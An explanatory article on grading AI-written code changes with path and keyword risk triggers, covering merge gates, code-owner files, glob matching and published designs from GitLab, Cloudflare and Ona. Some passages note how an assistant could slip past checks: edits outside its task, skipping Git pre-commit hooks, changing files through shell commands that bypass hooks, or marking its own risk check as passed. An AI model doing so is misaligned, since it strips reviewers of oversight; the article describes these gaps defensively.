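# Risk triggers on file paths and keywords for grading code changes made by AI assistants

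## What path and keyword triggers do to a code change

A risk trigger is a rule that raises the risk level of a code change when the change touches a listed file or contains listed text. A typical list covers sign-in and payment code, commands that delete data, and passwords left in the code. Software teams use the risk level to decide how closely a person has to read the change before it becomes part of the product. The rules are not learned from data. The same change always gets the same risk level, and anyone who can read the list can find out why.

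The rules matter here because AI coding assistants now write the changes. These assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, are language models with access to a project's files and tools. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes the assistants of 2026 as running commands, installing packages, editing files and submitting the finished work on their own, often with the developer's full permissions and little supervision.

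### One change, from edit to merge

In an invented example, customers of a web shop complain that the site signs them out halfway through checkout, and a developer asks an assistant to fix it. The assistant edits three files. It changes the session length from thirty minutes to thirty days in the folder for authentication (the code that establishes who a user is). It adds a statement to a maintenance script that deletes every stored session, so that the new length applies to everybody at once. It also rewrites a sentence on the help page. It then proposes merging the three edits together, which means adding them to the shared code from which the company builds its product. Such a proposal is called a change, though GitHub calls it a pull request, GitLab a merge request, and Meta a diff.

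Most programmers use "diff" more narrowly, to mean the list of lines a change removes and adds in each file. An altered line appears twice, once as a removed line with the old text and once as an added line with the new text. A simple trigger uses only this list.

A path trigger compares the location of each changed file with a path pattern, which describes a group of files such as "everything in the authentication folder". In the web shop, it fires on the change to the session length, but it would also fire if the assistant had only corrected the spelling of a comment in the same file. A content trigger searches the edited lines themselves, usually with a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of texts. For example, a regular expression that matches "delete" followed by "from", in capitals or not and with any amount of space between them, fires on the maintenance script,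 which may well be in a folder that no path pattern covers. More elaborate content triggers first parse the code into its grammatical parts to distinguish a command from a comment that mentions it.

Whoever writes a content trigger also has to decide whether it should scan removed lines. Scanning only the added lines can catch a new password, but the trigger has to scan removed lines to catch an assistant deleting a permission check.

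The triggers give each change a risk level (Low, Medium, High or Critical) and a reason. Each trigger has a minimum level, the lowest level a change can receive once that trigger has fired, and a change that matches no trigger receives the default level. If the web shop has assigned High to both of its triggers, the change is graded High, with a note that it edits session settings in the authentication folder and deletes stored sessions. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a design for grading merge requests on the company's code-hosting platform, also adds a tag for the risky domain. Its example of a reason is that the change modifies a session-token file and that four other pieces of software depend on this file. A path trigger could detect the change to the file, but finding the software that depends on it requires a map of dependencies.

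The reason is arguably more useful to a reviewer than the level, since it identifies which file to open first and gives her something to dispute. It also helps her notice edits outside the task. OWASP warns that assistants routinely make such edits and that reviewers who have the task in mind overlook them. It calls this the most common review failure with these tools, but gives no count. The maintenance script is one such edit. The developer asked for longer sessions, but a trigger on deletions fires regardless of the request.

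Once the change is on the server, a continuous integration service automatically builds the code and runs its tests, as it does for every proposed change. It can run the triggers alongside the tests. A merge gate, a check on the code-hosting server, blocks merging until the change meets the gate's conditions. One condition might be approval by a code owner, a person or team whose review the platform requests or requires for listed paths. Here, somebody from the authentication team reads the two lines, asks whether thirty days was intended, and gets the number reduced. The change then passes the gate, and the developer merges it.

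### The grade and what follows from it

A risk level does not block a code change by itself. A team may let Low changes merge after one ordinary review and require a code owner for High changes, or it may only display the level at the top of the page. GitLab deliberately does not use the level to block or approve merge requests, and it leaves routing changes to different reviewers for a separate, later project. It argues that routing requires a reliable judgement of which changes are risky, and that no such judgement exists yet.

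Alternatively, a project can skip the grade and let a path match trigger the action directly. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting in which a project names up to 15 teams and gives each a list of file patterns. When a change touches a matching file, that team must give a set number of approvals, from zero to ten. (Zero means that GitHub adds the team to the change for information only.) GitLab complains that under current practice, a harmless clean-up across 50 files gets, by default, the same review requirements as a three-line edit to critical sign-in code. A path list separates those two cases if the 50 files lie outside the listed folders. But neither a path list nor a risk level based on it can separate a harmless edit from a dangerous one inside the authentication folder.

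The best remaining argument for a separate grade is probably that a team can run the triggers in silent mode, recording their grades without acting on them. The team can then compare the grades with what its reviewers found before letting the triggers delay any work. GitLab plans to begin this way, in what it calls shadow mode. According to GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment*, the work item for that first stage, the scoring code existed but nothing yet called it, and no merge request showed a level. The design therefore describes the inputs and outputs clearly but provides no evidence that the grades are good.

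GitLab lists as an open question what a reviewer should do with a High grade when nothing depends on it. If reviewers go long enough without needing to act on the grades, they will presumably learn to ignore them, which is a reason to set an end date for the period when grades have no effect.

### Where a trigger can run

The earliest place a trigger can run is inside the assistant, before it writes to a file. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the assistant's work. One example blocks an edit if the file's path matches a protected pattern, and returns a reason to the assistant so that it can try another approach. Because the hook checks one edit at a time, it cannot grade the finished change. It also runs only for the tools it is attached to, so a hook on the editing tools does not check changes that Claude Code makes through shell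 commands (typed instructions to the operating system). When coverage must be complete, Anthropic suggests also scanning the working files whenever the assistant finishes a turn.

Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly warns that although the editor can ask for approval before an assistant edits a sensitive file, commands and other tools can still change the file, and auto-approval modes can bypass the request. Developers can generally loosen such controls on their own machines. In Claude Code, a single setting disables all hooks except those the developer's company manages centrally.

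The next opportunity to check a change comes just before a commit, a set of edits that the version-control program Git records. A check at this point can read everything the developer is about to save, whichever tool made the edit, so it also covers edits made through shell commands. But it is very easy to avoid. The Git manual documents an option that skips the check, and an assistant that can run commands can use that option too. Git also doesn't copy the check when a colleague copies the project, so the handbook on Git's website advises anyone who wants to enforce a policy to do so on the server.

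GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that a private or internal project can refuse any push of commits to the server if it touches listed paths. The rule also applies to every copy of the project on GitHub, and only people with bypass permission can get past it. Because the rule can only refuse changes, a team that listed its authentication folder would stop work on sign-in for everyone without that permission, since none of their changes to the folder could reach a reviewer.

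Refusing a push makes more sense for things that should never reach the server, such as embedded passwords and access keys. GitHub's *About delegated bypass for push protection* describes a content trigger that blocks such secrets. An organisation can choose who may override the block, and everyone else has to ask for approval.

At the merge gate a trigger can read the whole change as it would enter the product, and there is a person to send it to. Only administrators, or people with a role that includes editing the rules, can alter or remove the gate on GitHub, though they can also give chosen users, teams or programs the right to bypass it. Two details decide whether the gate holds:

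- On GitHub, anyone with write permission can by default set the result of any check, and so can any connected program with that permission. An assistant with write access could in principle mark its own risk check as passed. To close this hole, an administrator names the one program whose result counts.
- A grade goes stale. GitLab's design grades a merge request when it opens, or when its author marks it ready for review, and does not grade it again when new commits arrive; it only shows how many have arrived since. That is tolerable for a label. A gate that relied on such a grade would let a second commit through ungraded, so a trigger at the gate has to run again after every push.

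A team should therefore rely on the grade given at the merge gate, not on earlier checks. Running the same triggers earlier is still worthwhile, because they can refuse an assistant's change within seconds without taking up a reviewer's time. GitHub also advises companies that use agents to have security staff watch for attempts to bypass the rules.

### Why grading matters more now

These triggers matter because people can't read every change with care. The clearest figures on why come from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the significant lines of code per human-landed (merged) diff rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Together, these figures imply roughly three times as many lines per developer, but this is a rough estimate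 at best because they may not cover quite the same set of changes.

Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. The paper doesn't give the size of the drop, but it mentions thousands of diffs waiting for review in some large groups. The figures deserve some caution because they come from one company with unusual tools, and because the paper uses them to justify RADAR, Meta's system for approving low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

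Other evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent, and that Copilot's own reviewer has completed over 60 million reviews. These figures mostly describe AI reviewing code rather than writing it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared changes written by agents and by people within the same projects. Of the agents' changes, 71.08% had a recorded review. People alone did 8.08% of those reviews, compared with 25.21% for changes written by people. Agents alone did 57.63%, and the rest involved both. So only about 30% of the agents' changes had any recorded review by a person. Some maintainers surely read changes without leaving a comment, so the share that people actually read is higher.

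Human review also seems to take longer for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on how reviewers handle AI-written changes, reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

OWASP and GitHub both recommend human approval of all AI-written code. Risk levels are compatible with that advice as long as they only add scrutiny. They conflict with it when a team skips ordinary review for changes graded Low. The team then needs the trigger list to be right about the changes it doesn't flag as well as the ones it does.

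### When the grade is wrong

For each change, we can compare whether the triggers graded it High or Critical with whether it needed the extra review. Somebody has to judge whether the review was needed, usually afterwards.

| | Needed the extra review | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Graded High or Critical** | Correct flag | False positive |
| **Graded Low or Medium** | Miss | Correct pass |

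The spelling correction in the authentication folder is a false positive. The maintenance script would have been a miss if the assistant had submitted it as a separate change and the web shop had a path trigger for the authentication folder but no content trigger for deletions.

Two ratios summarise the table. Precision is the share of flagged changes that needed the extra review, or correct flags divided by the top-row total. Recall is the share of changes needing the extra review that the triggers flagged, or correct flags divided by the left-hand column total. Adding patterns to a list can raise recall and never lowers it, but it usually lowers precision because most new patterns also match harmless edits.

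False positives are easier to observe than misses. Reviewers see every false positive and tend to complain about it, so a team can estimate precision from the reviews it already does. To find misses, a team has to go back through a sample of unflagged changes or wait for something to break.

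## Setting the risk levels and the rule that combines triggers

The harm from a missed fault depends on which code it is in. A wrong word on a help page briefly embarrasses a company, while a wrong refund calculation can lead it to pay out money in error for weeks before anybody checks the accounts. A team should therefore work out what a fault in each part of its code could do before writing the patterns.

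*files you must review ai generated code*, a post on a personal website, ranks files by multiplying three properties: how much damage a fault would do, how easily the team could reverse it, and how quickly somebody would notice. A button in the wrong colour is at the low end of the ranking, and a configuration file that deletes a live database as soon as somebody applies it is at the high end. Each factor is a guess, so multiplying them suggests more precision than anyone has, but a team can ask the same questions without the arithmetic.

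The question about reversal is easy to get wrong because reverting the code doesn't undo the damage it has done. For example, restoring an earlier version of a file in Git doesn't recover money that the file's code has already paid out.

Suppose the web shop has been refunding the full price to customers who paid with a discount code. A developer asks the assistant for a fix, and the assistant alters three lines in the billing folder. The shop might grade this code and some other parts of its product as follows:

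| Code | Plausible fault | Can the team undo it? | When would somebody notice? | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help page | Wrong instructions | Yes | Within days, from complaints | None |
| Product search | Poor results | Yes | Within hours, from sales | Medium |
| Session settings | Strangers use an account left open on a shared computer | Only in part | Perhaps never | High |
| Maintenance script | Deletes the wrong records | Only from a backup | Within minutes | High |
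| Refund calculation | Pays out too much | Rarely | When the accounts are next due | Critical |

The reason for a level should name the consequence. Unblocked's *risk assessment*, the documentation of a commercial AI code reviewer, gives a useful pair of examples. It calls a rule that grades all changes to a database's structure as high risk too broad. It prefers a rule that gives the highest level to changes in one table of ledger entries, because no automatic process can repair those entries once they have settled. (A sample file in Unblocked's documentation nevertheless grades every such database change high, so the advice is evidently hard to follow.)

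### An action for each level

Each risk level should require something different of the team. The simplest way to check this is to write down what each level requires. If two levels have the same requirements, one of them is unnecessary.

Unblocked has five risk levels, from lowest to highest, but the product attaches only two outcomes to them. If a team turns on automatic approval, Unblocked approves changes at the bottom two levels when its code review also finds no issues. At the other three levels, it only posts a report. Unless a team attaches its own rules to the labels, "medium" and "highest" changes go through the same process.

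The four levels used here might require the following:

| Risk level | Required before merging |
|---|---|
| Low | One ordinary review |
| Medium | One ordinary review and a completed checklist for the area |
| High | Approval by a code owner |
| Critical | Approval by a code owner and a second person, and a written plan for undoing the damage |

The checklist comes from *I let my AI agents be advisory-only*, in which the developer Kawazoe describes a risk-grading service he built. When a change counts as high-risk, the service looks up questions the team has written for that area. For a change to a database's structure, one question is whether somebody has confirmed with a trial run that it can be reversed. The author or reviewer ticks each item and has to give a reason, in one line, only when the answer is no. The AI can comment on an item but can't tick it. The checklist takes a few minutes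 and, unlike a coloured label, directs the reviewer to a specific question.

A merge gate can check for an approval or a completed checklist but not whether somebody read carefully, so "review with extra care" is a poor entry for the right-hand column.

The team also needs enough people to carry out the actions it requires. If the two people who understand payments can read five changes a day between them, a Critical trigger that fires twenty times a day will leave changes waiting in a queue or approved unread. The team should then narrow the trigger or require less at that level.

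### GitLab's table of minimum levels

The fullest published table of levels is in GitLab's design. It sets a minimum level for each of six domains:

| Domain | How GitLab detects it | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, sessions and permissions | The meaning of the code, plus path patterns | High |
| Database migrations (scripted changes to a database) | Migration folders, SQL files, typical class names | High |
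| Cryptography and secrets | Words such as "cipher", "encrypt" and "vault" | Critical |
| Payments | Words such as "stripe", "billing" and "charge" | Critical |
| Compliance, audit and personal data | Patterns for audit events, data retention and personal data | High |
| Infrastructure and deployment | Configuration files for containers, servers and pipelines | High |

Audit logs, which record who did what in a system, are presumably on the list because faults in them take a long time to notice. A broken log doesn't disrupt customers, and it can also hide other faults.

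Alongside the table, GitLab computes a weighted score, which it calls the rubric. The rubric takes in the meaning of the change, the number of services it affects, earlier security findings, failed test runs, past incidents and the test coverage of the edited lines. GitLab gives no weights, though it puts the meaning of the change first. The rubric produces a level of its own, and the final risk level is the higher of the two:

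risk level = max(rubric level, domain minimum)

If several domains match, the highest of their minimum risk levels applies. A corrected comment in the authentication folder might rate Low under the rubric, but the domain minimum raises it to High. A clean-up across 50 harmless files can stay Low, because no domain matches and the rubric can account for unchanged behaviour.

Every domain in the table has a minimum above Medium, so any match puts a change in the top half of the scale, and Medium can come only from the rubric. For a team that works on infrastructure every day, nearly every change would be graded High, and the grade would hardly help anyone decide what to read first. GitLab plans to let groups of projects adjust the thresholds and add domains, but not in the first stage.

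Splitting the scoring between a language model and ordinary code is sensible. The model reads the diff and answers a fixed question about each domain, citing evidence, but never proposes a score. Ordinary code then turns the answers into a level, so the same answers always produce the same level. However, the model may answer differently when run twice on the same change, so this guarantees less consistency than a pure list of patterns.

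All of this is still a plan. The scoring code was not yet in use when GitLab described the first stage. In October 2026, the roadmap in GitLab's *ガバナンスの効いたコードレビューで、エージェント型開発の停滞を解消* (2026), the Japanese version of a blog post on AI code review, still listed risk assessment as a future feature.

Even when finished, this first version will only inform reviewers. It grades each merge request just once, so its levels will become outdated as the code changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system of AI reviewers that runs again when an engineer pushes fixes and reviews the average merge request 2.7 times. If GitLab's customers work similarly, the displayed level will often describe code that has since changed.

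A risk level that isn't updated does harm when a change starts out Low. A reviewer asks for an improvement, the assistant edits a payment file while making it, and the page still shows Low. The commit count beside the level doesn't show whether the new commits matter, and the reviewer would arguably have been better off with no level at all. Matching file paths takes almost no time, so GitLab could at least repeat it after every push, even if it ran the language model only once. Unblocked regrades the entire change whenever it re-reviews it.

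### Maximum, sum or tree

Several triggers can fire on one change, so a team needs a rule for combining them into one level. GitLab and Unblocked both use the maximum. The two main alternatives are a weighted sum and a decision tree.

Under the **maximum** rule, each trigger that fires sets a minimum level, and the change gets the highest of them. Neither the order of the triggers nor counting the same fact twice affects the result. This is convenient for GitLab, whose pipeline configuration file appears in both the rubric and the table of domains. Levels are also easy to explain, because one can always point to a trigger that was sufficient on its own.

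When a change gets the highest level assigned by any matching trigger, one broad trigger can decide the grade. Unblocked's *Risk scoring on pull requests shows you where to look* reports a case from the company's own code. A change added an optional column to a database table, one of the safest kinds of database change, but it received the highest level because the team's rule covered any statement that alters a table. A second rule matched at the next level down but couldn't lower the result. The team fixed the problem by narrowing the first rule. Taking the maximum also ignores how many triggers match, so a change that sets off five Medium triggers is still Medium.

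With a **weighted sum**, each trigger has a weight, and the change counts as risky if the total weight of the triggers that fire reaches a threshold. Kawazoe's service works this way, with a default threshold of 1.0.

Adding up trigger weights gives the wrong grade when a serious trigger has a weight just under the threshold. Suppose a team gives 0.4 each to three weak triggers (a configuration file, a widely shared helper file and the word "permission") and 0.9 to its authentication trigger. A change that sets off all three weak triggers scores 1.2 and counts as risky, while the web shop's change to the session length sets off only the authentication trigger, so it scores 0.9 and is not counted as risky.

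Raising the authentication weight to 1.0 fixes this case. Any trigger that should be enough by itself needs a weight at least equal to the threshold. But once a team has done this for all its serious triggers, those triggers behave as they would under a maximum rule, and summing weights affects only the weak ones.

Another problem with Kawazoe's published code is that it adds a path rule's weight once for every matching file. If the authentication folder has a weight of 0.5 (one of his example values), an edit to one file there scores 0.5 and stays under the threshold, while renaming a function across twenty files there scores 10. The sum then mostly measures how many files a change touches, which is the confusion GitLab complains about in current practice. Counting each rule once per change would fix this.

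Adding makes sense for signals such as a record of failed tests, an author new to the code and an unusually large diff. Each makes a fault somewhat more likely, and together they make it more likely still. Most path triggers, however, concern the damage a fault would do. A fault in the refund calculation would do just as much damage if everything else about the change were reassuring. So when several triggers each set a minimum risk level, a team should probably use the highest. If it also wants a sum, it should probably add up the weak signals and include their total as one more input to that maximum. GitLab's formula has this structure.

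**Decision tree.** A tree applies tests in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Cloudflare has published a simplified version of the one it uses:

1. If the change touches more than 50 files, or any security-sensitive file, it goes to the Full tier.
2. If it has at most 10 changed lines in at most 20 files, it is Trivial.
3. If it has at most 100 changed lines in at most 20 files, it is Lite.
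4. Anything else is Full.

The order of the tests matters because, if the second test came first, a six-line edit to the authentication folder would be graded Trivial before the security test ran. The 50-file limit has no effect in this version, since a change to more than 20 files can't be Trivial or Lite and is graded Full anyway.

Cloudflare's tree is equivalent to a maximum, because it grades a change by its size and assigns at least Full to any change that touches security-sensitive files. A tree with exceptions can express rules that a maximum can't, such as keeping a change in the authentication folder at Low if it alters only comments. Each exception adds a way to get a change past the list, so a team that doesn't need exceptions is better off with the maximum.

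The tier at Cloudflare decides how many AI agents read the change. These were the results for the month to 9 April 2026:

| Tier | AI agents | Reviews | Share of reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 24,529 | 19% | $0.20 |
| Lite | 4 | 27,558 | 21% | $0.67 |
| Full | 7 or more | 78,611 | 60% | $1.68 |

If every review had cost as much as the average Full review, the total would have been about $220,000. With the tiers, it was about $155,000, or 29% less. The true saving is probably smaller, because a small change would be cheap to review even with all the agents.

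The more important figure for a team that wants to copy the tree is the 60%. Grading a harmless change too high costs Cloudflare roughly a dollar and a half, and the company explains that it would sooner spend extra on the models than risk overlooking a security flaw. If the top tier instead took half an hour of a code owner's time, sending three reviews in five there would defeat the purpose. (The share of merge requests may be somewhat lower than the share of reviews, because large changes probably go through more rounds.)

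### Grading the refund fix

The web shop's refund fix alters three lines in one file. Cloudflare's code measures size as added lines plus removed lines. An altered line counts as both, so the fix has a size of six, which is within the limit for Trivial.

The level of review then depends on whether Cloudflare counts a billing file as security-sensitive. The company names the folders for authentication and cryptography, along with any path that sounds even remotely related to security, but it has not published its matching code. If billing counts, the fix goes to at least seven agents, including a security reviewer. If not, it goes to one general reviewer and a coordinating agent that runs on a cheaper model than usual.

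GitLab's rule gives a clearer answer. Its payment patterns include "billing", so the domain minimum is Critical, and the final level is Critical even if the rubric rates the change lower. This looks right given the consequences, but it depends on detecting the payment code. If the shop calculated refunds in a folder for returned orders, and the code contained none of the listed words, the outcome would depend on whether the language model recognised that the code moves money.

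Size alone is a poor guide to the risk of a change like the refund fix. GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines*, which cover human review of the company's own product, let small and straightforward changes skip the first reviewer and go directly to a maintainer. Examples include typo fixes and tiny refactors that don't change behaviour. The refund fix does change behaviour, but a busy developer could easily decide that its three lines are small and straightforward, and the change from thirty minutes to thirty days was even shorter.

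### The default level

No list is complete, so a team has to decide how to grade changes to code that it forgot to list. If it lists the risky code and grades everything else Low, nobody will notice the risky changes it misses in a forgotten folder. It can instead list the conditions under which a change is safe and send everything else to a person. This takes up more of the reviewers' time, but its mistakes are easier to catch, because reviewers will soon complain about unnecessary reviews.

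Ona, a company that sells AI coding agents, presents its policy as a list of safe conditions. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, gives six criteria, and a change must meet all of them to count as low-risk:

- It has fewer than 1,000 added and deleted lines in total.
- It doesn't touch protobuf files, which define the format of the messages that programs exchange.
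- It contains no database migrations.
- It leaves infrastructure and continuous integration settings alone.
- It doesn't alter the logic of authentication or permissions.
- It doesn't alter audit logging or monitoring.

At Ona, an AI agent checks each change against the criteria and reviews the code. If the change meets all the criteria and the agent finds nothing a person should look at, the agent approves it. Every other change goes to a person. Engineers can't declare their own changes low-risk, because Ona expects they would be tempted to game the system.

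Ona's criteria define low-risk changes, but five of the six are exclusions. A change that touches any of the five excluded areas needs a person, so apart from the size limit, Ona in effect has a list of risky code with a default of Low. The refund fix is short and touches none of those areas, so it meets every criterion, and only the agent's own judgement could still send it to a person. Ona may have little billing code, but a company with more of it that copied the list would have a serious gap.

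At Ona, a person always merges the change, and the company regards this as its main safeguard. But Stark describes engineers merging immediately, while the work is still fresh in their minds, which suggests that the person merging is often the author. In that case, the author may be the only person who has read the change.

The reported gains are large. Stark compares the four weeks before the switch with the four weeks after it, counting only changes written by people:

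| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for first approval | 2 hours 49 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Approved within ten minutes | 13% | 73% |
| Median lead time | 4.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Changes merged | 1,316 | 4,149 |

The drop in waiting time is easy to believe, since a program approves faster than a colleague does. The tripling of merged changes is harder to interpret. Engineers learned to write smaller changes because large ones were more likely to need a person's approval, and splitting the same work into more pieces produces more merges. Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Most importantly, Stark gives no count of faults, reversals or incidents for either period, so we can't tell from these figures whether the faster policy is safe.

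Ona chose its criteria after spending two weeks tracking which changes the human reviewer had approved without adding anything. This is a low-effort way to find candidates for a safe list. But a reviewer who approves a change without reading it also adds nothing, so such an approval may mean either that the change was harmless or that nobody read it.

A list of safe conditions would name what a change may contain, such as help pages and translations. A risky pattern should fire if *any* file in the change matches it, but a change is safe only if *every* file matches the safe list. Otherwise, a change that corrected a help page and rewrote the refund calculation would get the help page's risk level.

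With four levels, a team can combine the two approaches by making Medium the default. There is a catch when the combining rule is a maximum. Triggers can then only raise a level, so if every change started at Medium, none could ever be Low. The safe list therefore has to come first:

starting level = Low if every changed file is on the safe list, otherwise Medium

risk level = max(starting level, minimum levels of all triggers that fired)

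Under this rule, the help-page correction from the first example is Low when submitted by itself, a new folder is Medium until someone classifies it, and the refund fix is Critical. The drawback is that every unlisted change requires a checklist, which could become tiresome. If most of a team's code is harmless, a default of Low with one ordinary review is defensible, as long as someone reads every change.

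### Whether AI authorship should raise the level

GitLab's rubric includes one signal about authorship, which is whether an AI assistant was the main author of the change. This can raise the score but can't set a minimum level, because none of the six domains mentions authorship. Cloudflare's tree and Ona's criteria don't include authorship.

A team might reasonably want such a signal to prompt more human review of agents' changes. OWASP warns that assistants make edits outside their task that reviewers tend to overlook, and within the same projects, agents' changes are less likely than people's to have a recorded human review.

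As a general rule, though, raising the risk level for every AI-written change is probably a mistake. Authorship may affect how likely a fault is, but not how much damage it would do. A spelling correction on the help page is harmless whether an assistant or a person writes it. Authorship also becomes less useful as a trigger as assistants write more of the code, because a trigger that fires on nearly every change doesn't help reviewers choose what to read. Meta already attributes most of the recent growth in its developers' output to agents.

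Detecting AI-written changes is also a problem. GitLab checks whether the account that submitted the change matches patterns typical of service accounts (accounts that belong to programs). This should work for an agent that submits changes under its own account, but it can't detect code that an assistant writes on a developer's machine and the developer submits under her own name. GitLab publishes no figures on how many AI-written changes the method finds. A team could ask developers to label changes made with AI, but the record would miss any they didn't label.

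Those two problems make each other worse. If AI authorship means a higher risk level and a longer wait, developers have a reason to submit the assistant's work as their own, which makes the account name less informative about who wrote the change.

GitLab mentions a better use for the signal as a future step. It would weight each AI tool by its changes' record of incidents and reversals, so that a reliable tool would not get the same grade as an unreliable one. This requires a lot of history, which will be incomplete for the reasons just given, but a team can start collecting it in silent mode with little effort.

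In the meantime, the simplest policy is to apply the same triggers to everybody and set minimum levels that would be acceptable if an assistant had written every line. When authorship is known, it arguably matters more for deciding who may approve a change than for setting its level. The developer who asked for the refund fix has some distance from code she didn't write, but she also wants it merged, so her approval shouldn't count as the independent one for a High or Critical change.

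## Writing triggers on file paths

Once the web shop has decided that a fault in its refund calculation should be rated Critical, it still has to specify for a program which files calculate refunds. Folder names are an unreliable guide because developers arrange folders for their own convenience, and the code that moves money may be spread across several of them.

### From a function to its files

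It helps to list the product's sensitive functions before looking at folders. For the web shop, these might include taking payments, refunding them, signing people in, deciding who can see an order, deleting customer records and releasing a new version. Someone who knows the business but can't program could check this list for gaps, but not a list of path patterns.

The next step is to find the files behind each function. Imports, the lines that load code from another file or a published package, are probably the best place to look first. A file that sends money through a payment provider normally imports the provider's package, so searching for the package's name finds the file in any folder. The refund calculation may not import the package, since it may only do arithmetic. But the file that sends the refund imports the calculation, so the search should follow imports at least one step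 further.

A team can use past incidents to find files that nobody would think to list. For each serious fault, the team can look up the change that fixed it and note which files were edited, though this only finds code that has already broken. The people who maintain each area can usually name the files they would want to see before anyone changes them. A company that handles card numbers or health records often has to show an auditor which systems handle them. The audit documents list systems rather than files, but they may mention a nightly export script that no developer thinks of as payment code.

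Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes doing this work by hand. Rewind backs up other companies' data and lets AI approve some code changes. A person looked at every repository (a project's files and their history) and decided which paths AI may never approve changes to and how large a change can be before a person has to read it. Rewind stresses that this policy is not a template, which seems right because another company's folder names are of little use.

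A pattern for a whole folder is usually better than a list of its files, because it also covers files added later. If a folder mixes sensitive and harmless code, the team can list individual files, but it will have to keep that list up to date.

The last step is to test the patterns against the files that actually exist. Git's `ls-files` command prints the path of every file it tracks, and a short script can show which patterns match each one. Three results need attention:

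- A pattern matches no files. Somebody has mistyped it, or the folder has moved.
- A pattern matches far more files than its author expected.
- A file that the search identified as sensitive matches no pattern.

The third check requires the list of files from the team's search, so the team should save that list next to the patterns. The first check is easy to automate and worth running on every change, because nothing alerts the team when a path trigger stops matching any files.

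### How a pattern matches

Most tools use globs for path patterns, in which a star stands for any run of characters. A single star usually does not match a slash, so it stays within one folder, while two stars can span any number of folders. A slash at the start usually anchors the pattern to the top of the repository.

The table below applies the rules in GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* and *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* to eight paths. Under those rules, a pattern ending in a slash covers everything inside the folder, at any depth.

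| Path | `/auth/*` | `/auth/` | `auth/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `auth/session.ts` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `auth/tokens/refresh.ts` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `auth/.env` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `shop/auth/login.ts` | No | No | Yes |
| `docs/auth/README.md` | No | No | Yes |
| `Auth/session.ts` | No | No | No |
| `auth.ts` | No | No | No |
| `authentication/session.ts` | No | No | No |

The second row shows the most common mistake. Whoever writes `/auth/*` probably means the whole folder, but the pattern misses everything in subfolders. Removing the anchor, as in the last column, makes the pattern match the second sign-in folder inside `shop`, but also a page of documentation. For a sensitive function this is often worthwhile, since checking that false positive takes a reviewer only a minute.

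`.env` files often contain passwords, and they are hidden because their name starts with a dot. The file matches here because GitLab sets an option that lets a star match a leading dot. Without that option, the matching function GitLab uses would skip it.

The last three rows fail because of a capital letter, a file instead of a folder, and a longer name. A person reading the pattern would easily miss all three, but running the patterns on the real file list reveals them immediately.

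The same pattern can also match differently in different tools. Here is `auth/*`, with no slash at the start:

| Tool | `auth/session.ts` | `auth/tokens/refresh.ts` | `shop/auth/login.ts` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code-owner file | Yes | No | No |
| GitLab code-owner file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Path filter in GitHub Actions | Yes | No | No |
| Script using Python's `fnmatch` | Yes | Yes | No |

GitLab matches a path without a leading slash in any folder. GitHub mostly follows the rules of Git's ignore files, in which a slash in the middle of a pattern anchors the pattern to the top of the repository. In Python's standard `fnmatch` function, a star also matches slashes, so `*` works like `**`. `fnmatch` also requires every slash in the pattern to appear in the path, so `**/auth/*` misses the `auth` folder at the top of the repository, which GitLab and GitHub would find.

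Case sensitivity varies even within one company's products. GitHub's *About code owners* says that code-owner paths are case-sensitive, but its *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* describes case-insensitive patterns for the files that Copilot may not read. A team that copies a list from one setting to another should therefore test it again there. If the team writes its own trigger script, it should use the same pattern-matching library everywhere.

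### Code-owner files

Many projects already have a path list in the form of a code-owner file, a text file named CODEOWNERS that assigns people or teams to patterns. It is tempting to reuse this file for risk triggers, but it combines its lines differently from the maximum rule. On GitHub, when several lines match a file, only the last one counts. Suppose the web shop has these three lines:

```
*           @shop/developers
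/billing/   @shop/payments
*.ts        @shop/frontend
```

The refund fix edits `billing/refund.ts`. All three patterns match this path, but GitHub applies only the last one, so it asks the front-end team for a review and leaves out the payments team. Whoever added the last line probably wanted to give the front-end team its own files and didn't think about billing. Under a maximum rule, a harmless line couldn't cancel a serious one, whatever their order. Because order matters here, the most sensitive folders should go at the end.

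GitLab also uses the last match, but it lets a project divide the file into named sections and applies the rule to each section separately. If payments and front-end code have their own sections, the refund fix needs approval from both teams. Other programs may read the same file differently. Sourcegraph's *The CODEOWNERS format* warns that the company's code search tool ignores GitLab's section markers, so the tool would presumably name only one of the two teams as the owner.

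The version of the file that applies is the one on the base branch, the line of development that the change would join. If an assistant edits the refund code and deletes the payments team's line in the same change, GitHub still asks the payments team. (The deletion would affect the next change, so the file needs an owner too.)

Code-owner files can also fail without anyone noticing:

- GitHub ignores a file of 3 MB or more and skips any line with invalid syntax. It shows these errors to people who open the file on the site, but few people have a reason to.
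- Excluding paths with an exclamation mark doesn't work in GitHub's version, although it does in Git's ignore files and in GitLab's version.
- If a line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner. On GitLab, a rule without any valid owner counts as approved, because nobody could ever satisfy it.
- When a line lists two owners, GitHub accepts an approval from either of them. A team that wants both has to use another rule.

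The third failure is the most worrying for a risk list. If somebody renames the payments team during a company reorganisation, the rule for the billing folder stops requiring anything. A weekly script that checks whether every listed owner still exists would catch this.

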